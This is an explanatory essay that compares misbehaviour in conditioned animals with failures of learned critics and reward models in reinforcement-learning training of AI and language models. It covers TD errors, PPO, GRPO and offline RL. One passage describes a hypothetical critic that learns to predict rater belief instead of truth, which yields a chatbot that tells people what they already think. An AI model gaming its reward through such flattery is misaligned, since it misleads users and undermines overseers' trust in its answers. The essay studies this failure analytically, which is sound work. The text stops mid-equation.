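# What misbehavior in conditioned animals suggests about failures of learned-critic training

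## How a learned critic trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that acts that brought more reward become more likely. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. It grew out of animal laboratories, where psychologists trained dogs, rats and pigeons with food. That training sometimes failed in odd ways. Some animals drifted away from the task that earned them food, some went after the signal for food and neglected the food itself, and others kept repeating acts that earned nothing.

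Many AI systems learn from predicted reward, either alongside actual reward or in place of it. A component called the learned critic makes the predictions, and training adjusts the system's behavior to fit them. Whether the animal failures have counterparts in these systems depends on where the critic's predictions come from and how the rest of the system uses them.

### Two kinds of conditioning

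At the end of the nineteenth century, Ivan Pavlov showed that dogs would salivate at a bell or a flashing light if food regularly followed it. The dogs got the food no matter how much they salivated. Their salivation was a Pavlovian response, which means that a cue predicting something important triggers it, whether or not the response helps to obtain that thing.

A rat that happens to press a lever and gets a food pellet will press the lever more often. Lever pressing is an instrumental response, meaning that the animal learns it because of its consequences. B.F. Skinner, the American psychologist who made such experiments famous, called this kind of learning operant conditioning. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) recounts that Skinner considered it the building block of all behavior.

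Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe Pavlovian responses as automatic products of the expectation of reward that can compete with the actions an animal has learned to choose. So when a trained animal does something strange, an experimenter has to work out whether the behavior is a Pavlovian response or an action the animal learned to choose before blaming the training.

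### Learning from surprise

Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the late 1960s showed that an animal can fail to link a cue to food even when the two occur close together, contrary to what early theorists assumed. A rat first learns thoroughly that a light always comes before food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows on every trial, but the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. The light already fully predicts the food, so the food is no surprise and the rat has nothing left to learn.

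In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into an equation in which the size of the surprise determines the amount of learning. Their model treated a trial as a single event, so it could not describe when within a trial an animal expects its food. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved this problem in the 1980s with temporal-difference learning, which makes a new prediction at every moment and uses each new prediction to correct the one before (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

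Reinforcement learning drew deliberately on animal psychology. Sutton, who had studied psychology as an undergraduate, told Crair that he had been "mining the psychological literature for animals" while most AI researchers were writing rules of human reasoning by hand. He called reinforcement learning "basically instrumental learning". He and Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for their work on reinforcement learning.

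### Actor, critic and prediction error

A critic is useful because the consequences of an action are often delayed. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give the example of a rat in a maze. A wrong turn has no immediate penalty, and the rat may not reach the dead end until many steps later. It then has to work out which of its earlier turns to avoid next time.

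One answer is to divide the work between an actor and a critic. The actor, also called the policy, chooses the actions. The critic, in the narrow sense of the word, is a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, giving less weight to later reward. If the rat has such an estimate for every junction in the maze, it can recognize a turn from a promising junction to a poor one as a mistake before it reaches the dead end.

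The quantity that does this work is the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- s is the situation, or state, that the agent is leaving, and s′ is the one it arrives in.
- r is the reward it receives on the way.
- V(s) is the value that the critic had predicted for s, and V(s′) is the value it predicts for s′.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.
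- δ (delta) is the prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

The same number, δ, trains both the critic and the actor. The critic moves its old estimate slightly toward what happened by adding αδ to V(s), where α (alpha) is a small learning rate. The actor makes the action it just took more likely if δ was positive and less likely if it was negative. Because V(s′) is itself a prediction, the critic learns partly from its own predictions. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the critic learn before the final outcome is known.

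### A light before food

Suppose a light comes on, stays on through a short delay, and then food arrives. The food is a reward of 1, γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and α is one half. All values start at zero. The moments before the light stay at zero throughout because the animal can't use them to predict when the light will come on.

On the first trial, the error is zero until the food arrives. Then δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the delay rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the change from light to delay produces an error before the food arrives: δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. This raises the value of the light to 0.25. On the third trial, the appearance of the light produces an error of 0.25, because the animal moves from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.25.

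| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error as the delay begins | Error when food arrives | Value of the light after the trial | Value of the delay after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

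The errors in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding. Learning moves the error from the food to the earlier light, where it stays because nothing predicts the light. If the experimenter then withholds the food, the error at the usual mealtime is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Blocking follows from the same arithmetic. A sound added on trial 11 would gain almost no value, because the error at the food would already be almost zero.

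This table is why the rule became central to theories of animal learning. Schultz and colleagues compared it with recordings from single dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. To get a drop of juice in one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared. Early in training, most of the neurons fired in a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its resting rate exactly when the juice had been due. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons behaved this way.

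Abstract quantities rarely match brain activity this closely, and Dudhabhate and Costa stress that the match gave experimenters a precise claim to test. Later work went beyond correlation. In one experiment they describe, researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, and the rats then learned about a cue that blocking would otherwise have kept them from learning about. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated one type of neuron in the brains of untrained mice. The dopamine neurons downstream responded to the change in that input over time, much as the formula requires. Researchers still dispute how much of what dopamine does the formula explains. But something close to δ seems to operate in both animals and trained critics, so the comparison between them is more than a loose analogy.

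### Three kinds of predicted feedback

In the example, the critic's prediction replaces food only briefly, until the food comes or fails to come and corrects the prediction. Experienced feedback is the reward or outcomes that occur after the agent acts, while predicted feedback is a learned estimate used in their place during training. Current training methods differ a good deal in how soon experienced feedback corrects the prediction, and in some of them it never does.

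The example most closely resembles a value function trained on rewards that do occur. For a language model, each action is the choice of one token (a word or a piece of one), and the state is the text so far. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains a value function, the critic, alongside the model and judges each token against the critic's prediction. After each batch of answers, PPO moves the critic's estimates toward the rewards that the batch received. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that these updates keep the critic current as the actor, the language model, changes.

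A reward model supplies the reward during training, whereas a value function forecasts reward that is still to come. The reward model is a network trained to predict how people would score an output, and developers use it because they cannot pay people to read millions of answers. It is one kind of grader, which is anything that scores a model's output during training, such as a program or another language model. The reward model usually scores the finished answer and stays fixed while the actor trains against it. If its scores differ from those people would have given, nothing in the training loop reveals the error.

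The critic, or value function, is easy to confuse with the reward model because early training from human feedback used both at once. According to *Le Critique* (2026), developers typically built the critic as a copy of the language model that output a single number. When a reward model supplied the scores, the critic predicted the reward model's score, which was itself an estimate of a person's judgment. Such a critic can predict the reward model's scores perfectly and still be quite wrong about what the person would think.

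In the remaining case, known as offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a value function from a fixed record of past actions and results and cannot test it by acting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers accept this restriction because a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments. If the actor comes to favor actions that the record hardly contains, the critic has little data for estimating their value. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no new reward arrives to correct a bad estimate, so errors can build up into consistent overestimates.

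### Which methods use which

Value functions became less common in language-model training but have begun to return. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed strong results from its reasoning model R1 using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value function. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right and each right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so a right answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, before any rescaling. Every token in an answer gets the same credit. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers then largely abandoned critics, which take up memory and often estimate value badly.

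Wei and colleagues also tested when that choice helps, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when each update drew on few attempts, but GRPO caught up as the number of attempts increased. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched the PPO version that relied least on its critic at about 256 answers per update. On longer command-line tasks, it needed about 2,000. Critics are therefore worth using mainly when attempts are scarce or expensive, as they are in long agent tasks.

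The GLM family of open models, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has used both approaches. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training for reasoning with a form of GRPO and no value function. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) brought back a trained value function to train GLM-5.2 on agent tasks, where the system learns from one attempt per task and has no group of attempts to compare it with. They updated the critic twice for every update of the actor, because an inaccurate critic produced noisy error signals and destructive changes to the actor. In their tests, a smaller model trained with this method solved 29.8 percent of a standard set of software repair tasks, against 27.0 percent with an improved GRPO.

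Training without a value function can still rely on predicted feedback. GRPO needs a score for every answer, and a learned grader may supply it. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each health question in the training set came with a list of weighted criteria. A language model judged whether an answer met each one, and the weighted total became the reward. *GLM-5* likewise used judge models or other evaluation systems for its reasoning tasks. For general conversation, its developers combined hand-written rules with two kinds of reward model. They warn that the kind that outputs only a score is more vulnerable to an actor that exploits superficial patterns. GRPO avoids learned judgment entirely only when a program checks the answer, for example by running the code.

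Most current work on fixed data comes from robotics and game research. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a network to simulate the video game Minecraft from recorded play and trained a reward model on the same recordings. The actor practiced only inside the simulation, while a value function learned from the simulated rewards. Their agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. So critics can be useful even when they are never checked against real outcomes, at least if something keeps the actor near familiar behavior. Dreamer 4 used a penalty that discouraged the actor from departing from a frozen copy of itself that imitated the recorded players.

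Other robot builders limit how far they trust the estimates. *OVOGO* (2026) learns long-term values only from actions in its dataset, because nobody has observed where the actor's new actions lead. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) first trains its value function on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. The robot then attempts tasks such as folding laundry or making espresso, people record whether it succeeded, and the value function trains again on those results.

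### Wrong predictions and accurate ones badly used

A system that learns in any of these ways can go wrong because its prediction is wrong or because it uses an accurate prediction badly. The behavior may look the same from outside in either case.

Rats give a simple example of a wrong prediction. Daw and colleagues review experiments in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food, then either eats until it is full or learns to associate the food with illness. After long training, many rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Daw and colleagues attribute this to a stored value that was correct when the rat was hungry and has not been updated since. A language model's critic, however, can be wrong from the start. A critic is mainly meant to track how value rises and falls within a single answer, but *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO critics fail to do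 this, although they can distinguish one answer from another.

A thought experiment in the online essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* illustrates the other case. Human raters train a chatbot's critic by rewarding answers that seem honest. A critic that tracks whether an answer is true will predict their ratings fairly well, but because raters make mistakes, one that tracks whether the rater will believe the answer will predict them better, so training favors it. This critic predicts reward very accurately, and an actor that follows it learns to tell people what they already think. (The essay notes that present language models are not built from separate parts in this way.) Pavlov's dogs are a harmless example of the same type. They correctly expected food and drooled as a result, although drooling did nothing to bring the food.

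The remedy for misbehavior depends on whether the critic's prediction is wrong. More experience should correct a wrong prediction. If a sated rat presses the lever, eats and finds the food unrewarding, the stored value will fall. If the prediction was already accurate, more experience will only confirm it, so the remedy has to change what the critic predicts or how the prediction governs action.

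## Instinctive drift in trained raccoons, pigs and chickens

Some of the animals that Keller and Marian Breland trained got worse the longer they practiced. The Brelands, former graduate students of Skinner, opened Animal Behavior Enterprises in 1947. The business supplied trained animals to zoos, fairs, department stores and television commercials, and by 1961 the Brelands had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Their first published report on the work was wholly optimistic, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described the failures.

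### The Brelands' cases

For one display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put money in a piggy bank. It easily learned to pick up a single coin for food. They then added a metal box and fed the raccoon only when it dropped the coin inside. The raccoon had trouble letting go, and it rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When it had to deposit two coins to get food, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food, yet it got worse with time and made the display unworkable. Raccoons handle food in much the same way, and the Brelands suggest that rubbing helps to get the shell off a crayfish.

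In a similar task, each pig had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for one reward. At first the pigs delivered the coins quickly and neatly. After some weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop a coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins about 6 feet, and it no longer earned enough food to get through the day. The Brelands suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough, but this rooting grew stronger even when they made the animals much hungrier.

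Some chickens failed at a task that required them to deliver toys in small plastic capsules to customers. The chicken pulled a loop to release a capsule, which rolled down a short slide and stopped near the end. The chicken then knocked it out to the customer with one or two pecks and got food. About 20 percent of the chickens never became reliable. After delivering a few capsules, they began to grab them, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor, as a chicken might break open a seed pod or kill an insect. Some birds did this with more than half of their capsules, even though it earned no food. This behavior almost always started when the capsules began to roll. Earlier in training, when the trainer set the capsules down by hand, the same birds had pecked them off the slide correctly.

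A moving ball also disrupted the behavior of chickens trained to play baseball. The chickens pulled a loop to swing a small bat, and food arrived at the far end of the cage if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage to photograph the act, well-trained birds jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction. They had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it never brought food, but the Brelands had to put the cage back to stop them.

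The Brelands' best-known exhibit, the dancing chicken, came about by accident. They wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before getting food. More than 50 percent of the birds began to scratch at the platform, as chickens do on the ground before eating, and about another 25 percent developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. The longer the wait, the more persistent the scratching became. So the Brelands added a four-note tune and advertised the bird as a dancing chicken. It scratched about twice a second for 15 seconds, or about 30 times for each meal, although it only had to stand on the platform to be fed.

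The Brelands gave the name instinctive drift to the general pattern, in which a trained, rewarded action gradually gives way to the species' own food-getting behavior. They blamed three of psychologists' untested assumptions: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that a trainer can attach any response to any signal about equally well.

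### How good the evidence is

Drift usually set in after the animal had learned its task. The pigs had worked well for weeks, and the baseball chickens were experienced performers. The raccoon is an exception, because its trouble began as soon as the box appeared. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016), which presents a mathematical model of animal learning, leaves out this early trouble in its retelling, where the raccoon progresses rapidly and only later starts to hold on to its token.

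Drift also made most of these animals lose food or wait longer for it. Chickens got nothing for the capsules they dragged into the cage, and the pig and the raccoon delayed food they could have had at once. The animals also worked harder than they needed to, which contradicted the "law of least effort", the assumption that an animal settles on the easiest way to get its reward. The dancing chicken wasted effort but lost no food, because the timer ran for as long as it stood on the platform. The Brelands conceded that this case might be explained by Skinner's theory of accidental reinforcement, in which food strengthens whatever the animal happened to be doing when the food arrived.

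The evidence that hunger worsened the drift is weaker. The Brelands write that greater hunger intensified the drift in general, but they describe this effect only in the pig, where it is hard to separate from the effect of practice. The pig's rooting was getting worse every day anyway, and a pig that roots instead of delivering coins eats less and gets hungrier. Only a comparison with equally practiced, better-fed pigs could have shown whether hunger or practice was responsible.

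All of this evidence comes from trainers' reports, without controls. The Brelands picked their examples "more or less at random" from a larger number of failures, and they give no count of the pigs and no day-by-day record of any animal. Their figures for chickens are hard to reconcile, since about 20 percent failed the capsule task, yet "most chickens" started grabbing and shaking once the capsules rolled. But the effects were large, and the Brelands had a commercial reason to get rid of them if they could. Their reports are good evidence that drift happens, but not of how often or why.

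Some behaviorists read the paper as a renunciation of operant conditioning. In a 2001 interview on the website of CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland recalled that Skinner himself took it that way at first, though they later made up. She said the couple had wanted psychologists to look at animals other than rats and pigeons and had never meant to abandon operant conditioning.

### Rats that hunt ball bearings

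Psychologists were rewarding animals with tokens long before the Brelands trained their pigs. *Token Reinforcement*, an article from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, traces the method to the 1930s, when chimpanzees earned coin-like tokens and exchanged them for food. In the 1960s and 1970s, rats pressed levers for marbles that they could also exchange for food.

Robert Boakes and colleagues (1978) reproduced misbehavior in the laboratory using a token. Their rats had to deposit a ball bearing in a hole to get a reward, much as the raccoon had to deposit its coin. Rats working for food tended to hold on to the bearing, mouthing and pawing it before letting it go.

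William Timberlake, a psychologist at Indiana University, removed the deposit requirement from the task. With two undergraduates, Glenda Wahl and Deborah King, he rolled a ball bearing through a rat's chamber to signal that food was coming. *William Timberlake* (Arnet, 2019) describes what they observed and filmed, which they published in 1982. The rats chased the bearing as if it were prey. When they caught it, they inspected, handled and chewed it, although a rat intent on getting food efficiently had no reason to do so.

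The rats had never met live prey. Timberlake and Washburne (1989), in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey*, note that rats dig at, seize, carry and bite a bearing in the same ways they attack insects. Pairing the bearing with food was enough to increase this behavior, even when food did not depend on touching it. They also cite a 1988 experiment in which earlier poisoning stopped rats from eating but not from hunting the bearing. Perhaps hunting does not depend on how much the rat wants the food, or perhaps the bearing kept an outdated stored value, as the lever did for Daw's overtrained rats.

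### Food substitute or foraging sequence

The Brelands proposed that strong instincts overpower conditioned behavior. This fits the cases but doesn't explain what triggers the instinct or why it can take weeks to appear.

Pavlovian conditioning can trigger drift. Food follows every time a pig carries its coins to the bank, so the coin becomes a signal for food. According to the stimulus substitution hypothesis, an animal comes to treat such a signal as if it were the food itself, so the pig roots at the coin and the chicken pounds the capsule. This would explain why drift appears after successful training, since each successful delivery strengthens the link between coin and food. The account doesn't require the pig to make a mistaken prediction, because the coin does precede food.

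In 1975 Timberlake and another student, Douglas Grant, tested stimulus substitution by using a live rat as the signal for food. Whenever this rat appeared on a platform, food followed. If rats treat a signal for food as food, the hungry rats should have bitten or gnawed the signal rat. The experimenters stood ready to intervene, Arnet reports, but didn't need to. The hungry rats sniffed and explored the other rat, as rats do when they look for food together.

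Timberlake concluded that conditioning engages a whole inherited system of food-getting behavior, and that the signal's features determine which part appears. Rats chase and bite when the signal is a small object that rolls away, and sniff when it is another rat. With Wahl and King, he called this the "appetitive structure" view. It combines the instincts the Brelands described with a Pavlovian trigger, and would explain why the capsules caused so little trouble until they moved.

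If the view is right, species that hunt moving prey should take more interest in a ball bearing than species that eat mostly plants. Timberlake and Washburne tested seven kinds of rodent, all raised in the laboratory. They dropped a live cricket into the cage of each of six animals per species and recorded how many killed it. They then gave four other animals of each species ten rolling bearings a day. For the first 10 days, food arrived as each bearing left the chamber, whatever the animal did. For the next 12 days, food arrived only if the animal had touched the bearing. For the last 14 days, no food came with the bearings.

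| Species, from most to least carnivorous | Animals that killed the cricket | Touched the bearing when food came regardless | Head in food tray when food came regardless | Touched the bearing when food required it | Touched the bearing after food stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100% | 7.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 35% |
| California mouse | 100% | 10% | 65% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| Deer mouse | 83% | 12.5% | 72.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
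| White-footed mouse | 83% | 7.5% | 65% | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33% | 5% | 52.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33% | 2.5% | 70% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Cotton rat | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

*Figures for the bearing and the tray are average percentages of trials over the last three days of each stage.*

The hunters handled the bearing far more than the plant-eaters did, often in the same way they handled crickets. Deer mice approached both with squinted eyes and wrinkled noses, then pounced, while California mice boxed at both with their front paws. But the results in the third and fourth columns are evidence against the idea that every signal for food attracts attack. When food came regardless of what the animals did, most of these species, unlike rats, used the bearing as a cue to go to the food tray, as an efficient learner should. Timberlake and Washburne suggest that the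 bearings may have come too close together, or been too large and heavy, to pass for prey.

The higher figures in the fifth column are not drift, because the animals by then had to touch the bearing to get food. The last column is more informative, since it shows that after two weeks without any food, the four more carnivorous species still touched the bearing on 35 to 53 percent of trials, well above their rates before training. Something other than current reward was keeping the behavior going, though with four animals per species the exact figures mean little. Practice did not always strengthen the hunting. The two grasshopper mice that responded least showed more interest in the bearing after 5 days of conditioning than after 12.

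### The behaviorists' reply

Many behaviorists doubted that the theory of reward needed such an overhaul. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, argues that critics confuse the effects of a reward with the effects of the schedule on which it arrives. Rats that can earn food only at fixed intervals will drink to excess if water is available, even though no one meant to reward drinking. On this view, odd behavior during training is a known side effect of certain schedules and doesn't show that reward has stopped working.

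Reward can also strengthen such side effects, as it does other behavior. In *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (2025), rats that got food only if they licked at the water drank more than control rats whose food did not depend on licking, even though long delays separated the licks from the food. The same could be true of the Brelands' pigs. A pig that rooted at its coins still got them to the bank eventually, and the food that followed may have strengthened the rooting along with the carrying.

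That account is plausible for the pig and perhaps for the raccoon. It works less well for the chickens, because hauling in a capsule lost them the reward, and chasing the baseball had never been possible before, so it could not have been rewarded. It also doesn't explain why successive pigs all took to rooting. If food merely strengthened whatever a pig happened to be doing on the way to the bank, different pigs should have developed different habits.

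The two sides may be closer than they sound. *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model* (Burgos, 2015) explains misbehavior with a simulated network that learns by the same rule in Pavlovian and operant conditioning. On this account, drift needs no special kind of learning. But Burgos starts from the traditional definition of misbehavior as an unnecessary, species-typical response that interferes with the necessary one, which assumes that the animal has some responses before training.

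*The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* models the raccoon's coin as gaining value through ordinary learning, because the coin predicts food. That value alone does not explain why the raccoon rubs the coin, so the model adds an inborn bias. It represents this bias with a number, β, which sets how strongly the learned value of an act drives the animal to perform it and can differ between acts.

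Suppose that dropping the coin in the box has a value of 1 and rubbing it has a value of 0.5, and that the chance of each act is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its value. If β is 2 for both acts, the raccoon drops the coin 73 percent of the time. If β for rubbing is 6, it drops the coin only 27 percent of the time, although neither value has changed. The raccoon already knows which act brings more reward, so more accurate predictions would not stop the rubbing. For an AI system to drift in the same way, something besides reward would have to favor certain acts. The habits that a language model forms in pretraining, when it learns to predict text before any reward is used, might do this.

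## Pecking that costs the pigeon its food

Experiments with pigeons in the late 1960s included the controls and counts that the Brelands' reports lacked. They showed a similar conflict in a simple movement, a bird's peck at a lit disk. Theorists later wrote equations for what goes wrong.

### A lit key before food

A pigeon chamber usually has a small disk on one wall, called a key, that lights up from behind, and a grain tray below it. Experimenters used to teach a bird to peck the key by rewarding movements that came closer and closer to a peck. In their 1968 experiments, Brown and Jenkins tested whether they could skip this training by lighting the key for several seconds and then offering grain whether or not the bird had pecked.

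In *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, Lewon and Domjan (2026) report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at least once in 160 trials. Most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40. Pecking did not reliably appear in control groups, such as birds that got the grain before the light. Brown and Jenkins called the effect autoshaping.

The first peck is the most important because no earlier peck could have been rewarded. Once a bird had pecked, grain that happened to arrive soon afterward could have strengthened the pecking by accident. Ordinary reward may also have kept the bird pecking, because in most of the groups a peck turned off the light and brought the grain at once. Brown and Jenkins also trained 12 birds whose pecks at the lit key had no such effect. Wasserman (1973), in *The effect of redundant contextual stimuli on autoshaping the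 pigeon's keypeck*, points out that 7 of these 12 pecked very little or not at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a light paired with food can start the pecking, but weaker evidence that the pairing alone keeps it going.

Wasserman's own experiments suggest that the bird also needs something definite to peck at. He gave six pigeons 60 trials a day in which pecking made no difference. At first the key was the only light in the chamber, and in a week only one bird pecked it, on no more than 7 percent of a day's trials. The birds had learned that the light meant food, since several bobbed their heads in a corner or pushed them into the grain tray when it came on. When Wasserman left a lamp burning in the chamber, the other five pecked at the key within two sessions. A lit key brightens everything around it in a dark chamber, but with the lamp on, the key itself became the best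 signal for food. Timberlake's rats also responded according to the kind of signal, chasing a rolling bearing but only sniffing at another rat.

The timing of the pecks is hard to explain by accidental reward, which should favor whatever the bird does just before the grain arrives. Four of Wasserman's six pigeons pecked most in the first 2 seconds of the 8-second light and less as the grain came closer.

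### When a peck cancels the food

Under an omission schedule, making a particular response cancels the reward. Sheffield developed the method in 1965 with dogs, which lost their food on any trial in which they salivated at the signal. One of them, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials. A dog may have little control over its saliva, but psychologists treated the pigeon's peck as a standard example of behavior controlled by its consequences, so omission should have stopped it.

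In 1969 Williams and Williams tried the method with 13 pigeons. They lit the key for 6 seconds and then gave grain if the bird had not pecked. If it did peck, the light went off and it got no grain on that trial. Ten birds worked under this rule from the start. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten began to peck anyway and only one stopped. Other birds, which had first earned food by pecking, slowed down slightly when the rule changed but kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that only one pigeon collected more than 90 percent of the available food.

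Psychologists call this result negative automaintenance. Grain never came on a trial with a peck, so it could not have rewarded pecking directly. But grain followed the light whenever the bird did not peck, so each of these trials renewed the light's link to food and the key's attraction. After a run of pecks, the light predicted food less well and the attraction weakened, until the bird went a trial without pecking and was fed. Pecking in the experiment rose and fell in this way.

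Williams and Williams then lit a second key at the same time as the first. Pecks at the second key did no harm, and the pigeons came to prefer it. When the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles without warning, the birds soon moved their pecks to the newly harmless one. They seemed unable to stop pecking, but they could change which key they pecked. Lesaint and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this than an understanding of consequences. Food always followed when a bird pecked the harmless key and never when it pecked the other, so the harmless key became the better signal for food and attracted more pecks.

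The pigeons may have pecked because turning off the key light was rewarding. On trials that ended in food, the light went off just as the grain appeared, so a bird might have come to like seeing it go off, and a peck turned it off immediately. *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (Schwartz, 1972) tested this idea with four untrained pigeons. Schwartz left the key lit while the birds ate, so the light went off when the food was taken away. For two of the birds, he also made a peck cancel the grain without turning off the light. If the light going off had been the reward, pecking should have collapsed. Instead, the four birds pecked on 47, 50, 65 and 66 percent of trials, and the two highest figures came from the birds whose pecks left the light on.

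Pigeons may have two kinds of key peck that look much alike. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long each peck held the key down. Almost all pecks under the omission schedule were very short, as were the first pecks under any schedule. Selectively rewarding short pecks did not change how often they occurred, whereas reward did affect the frequency of longer pecks. They proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding behavior and that food triggers them directly. If so, the omission schedule relied on reward to control a movement that reward hardly affects.

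### A dispute over the size of the effect

Schwartz's pigeons lost about half to two-thirds of their grain. Ten of the 13 birds in the original experiment pecked on a smaller share of trials than any of Schwartz's, so they lost less.

Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective*, put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions and found hardly any pecking. Some of the birds had first spent 14 to 16 sessions with a light that simply preceded food, others had spent 168 to 237, and the rest had briefly earned food by pecking. Omission cut the average rate to 1.3 pecks a minute, whatever the earlier training. The researchers estimated that the birds were settling close to the rate at which pigeons peck a key without any training.

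In the 2006 experiment, unlike the 1969 one, the key stayed lit for a fixed time after a peck. Every bird in 2006 had also been trained beforehand, whereas most of the 1969 birds had not. The light's fixed duration is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two of Schwartz's pigeons also had a fixed duration and pecked more than the others. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds themselves differed. In their simulation, one learning system plans how to get food and another draws the bird toward whatever signals food. Simulated birds lost almost half their food when the second system had a weight of 0.9, and soon stopped pecking when it had a weight of 0.2.

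That shows how both results could be true, but Lesaint and colleagues chose the weights by hand to match the two experiments. Chance alone is unlikely to have put nearly all the persistent birds in one laboratory and the others in another. Lesaint and colleagues mention breeding, housing and training as possible influences, but nobody compared these between the two groups. The evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size, since Schwartz replicated it and other researchers found similar results in rats and rabbits.

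### Chicks that had to run away from food

Approach can be as hard to suppress as pecking. In 1986 Hershberger put chicks in what he called a looking-glass situation, where they had to run away from food they could see to get it. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) reports that they could not learn to do this. As with the pigeons under omission, the chicks' natural response to food kept them from eating.

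The chicks may have failed because they never learned that running away worked, or because they learned it but couldn't act on it. Dayan and colleagues cite an older observation by Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem solving in animals, that separates these possibilities better. Köhler put food on the far side of a boomerang-shaped fence. Dogs released well away from the food ran around the fence and ate, while those released close to the fence ran straight at the food and didn't reach it. Dogs can find the way around, but being near the food seems to strengthen their tendency to run straight at it enough to override that ability.

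### A model in which the values are right

Dayan and colleagues built a small model of the pigeon's choice to show how accurate learning can produce such behavior. On each trial the bird either withholds its peck (N, for "no-go") or pecks (G, for "go"). Withholding brings a reward of 1 and pecking brings 0. The bird learns three numbers, which all start at zero:

v ← v + η(r − v), after every trial

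q_N ← q_N + η(r − q_N), only after a trial on which it withheld

q_G ← q_G + η(r − q_G), only after a trial on which it pecked

- r is the reward on that trial, 1 or 0.
- η (eta) is the learning rate, like α in the critic's update.
- v is the average reward that the bird expects when the light comes on, whatever it does.
- q_N and q_G are the rewards it expects from withholding and from pecking.

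Each line applies the critic's update to a trial of a single step, so there is no later value to add.

An ordinary learner would compare each action with the average. The difference q_N − v is the advantage of withholding, and q_G − v is the advantage of pecking. The choice depends only on the gap between the two advantages, so v cancels out. Dayan and colleagues change this by giving the advantages a weight of 1 − ω and adding ωv to the strength of pecking alone. Now v no longer cancels, and the probability of withholding becomes:

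p(withhold) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q_N − q_G) − ωv])

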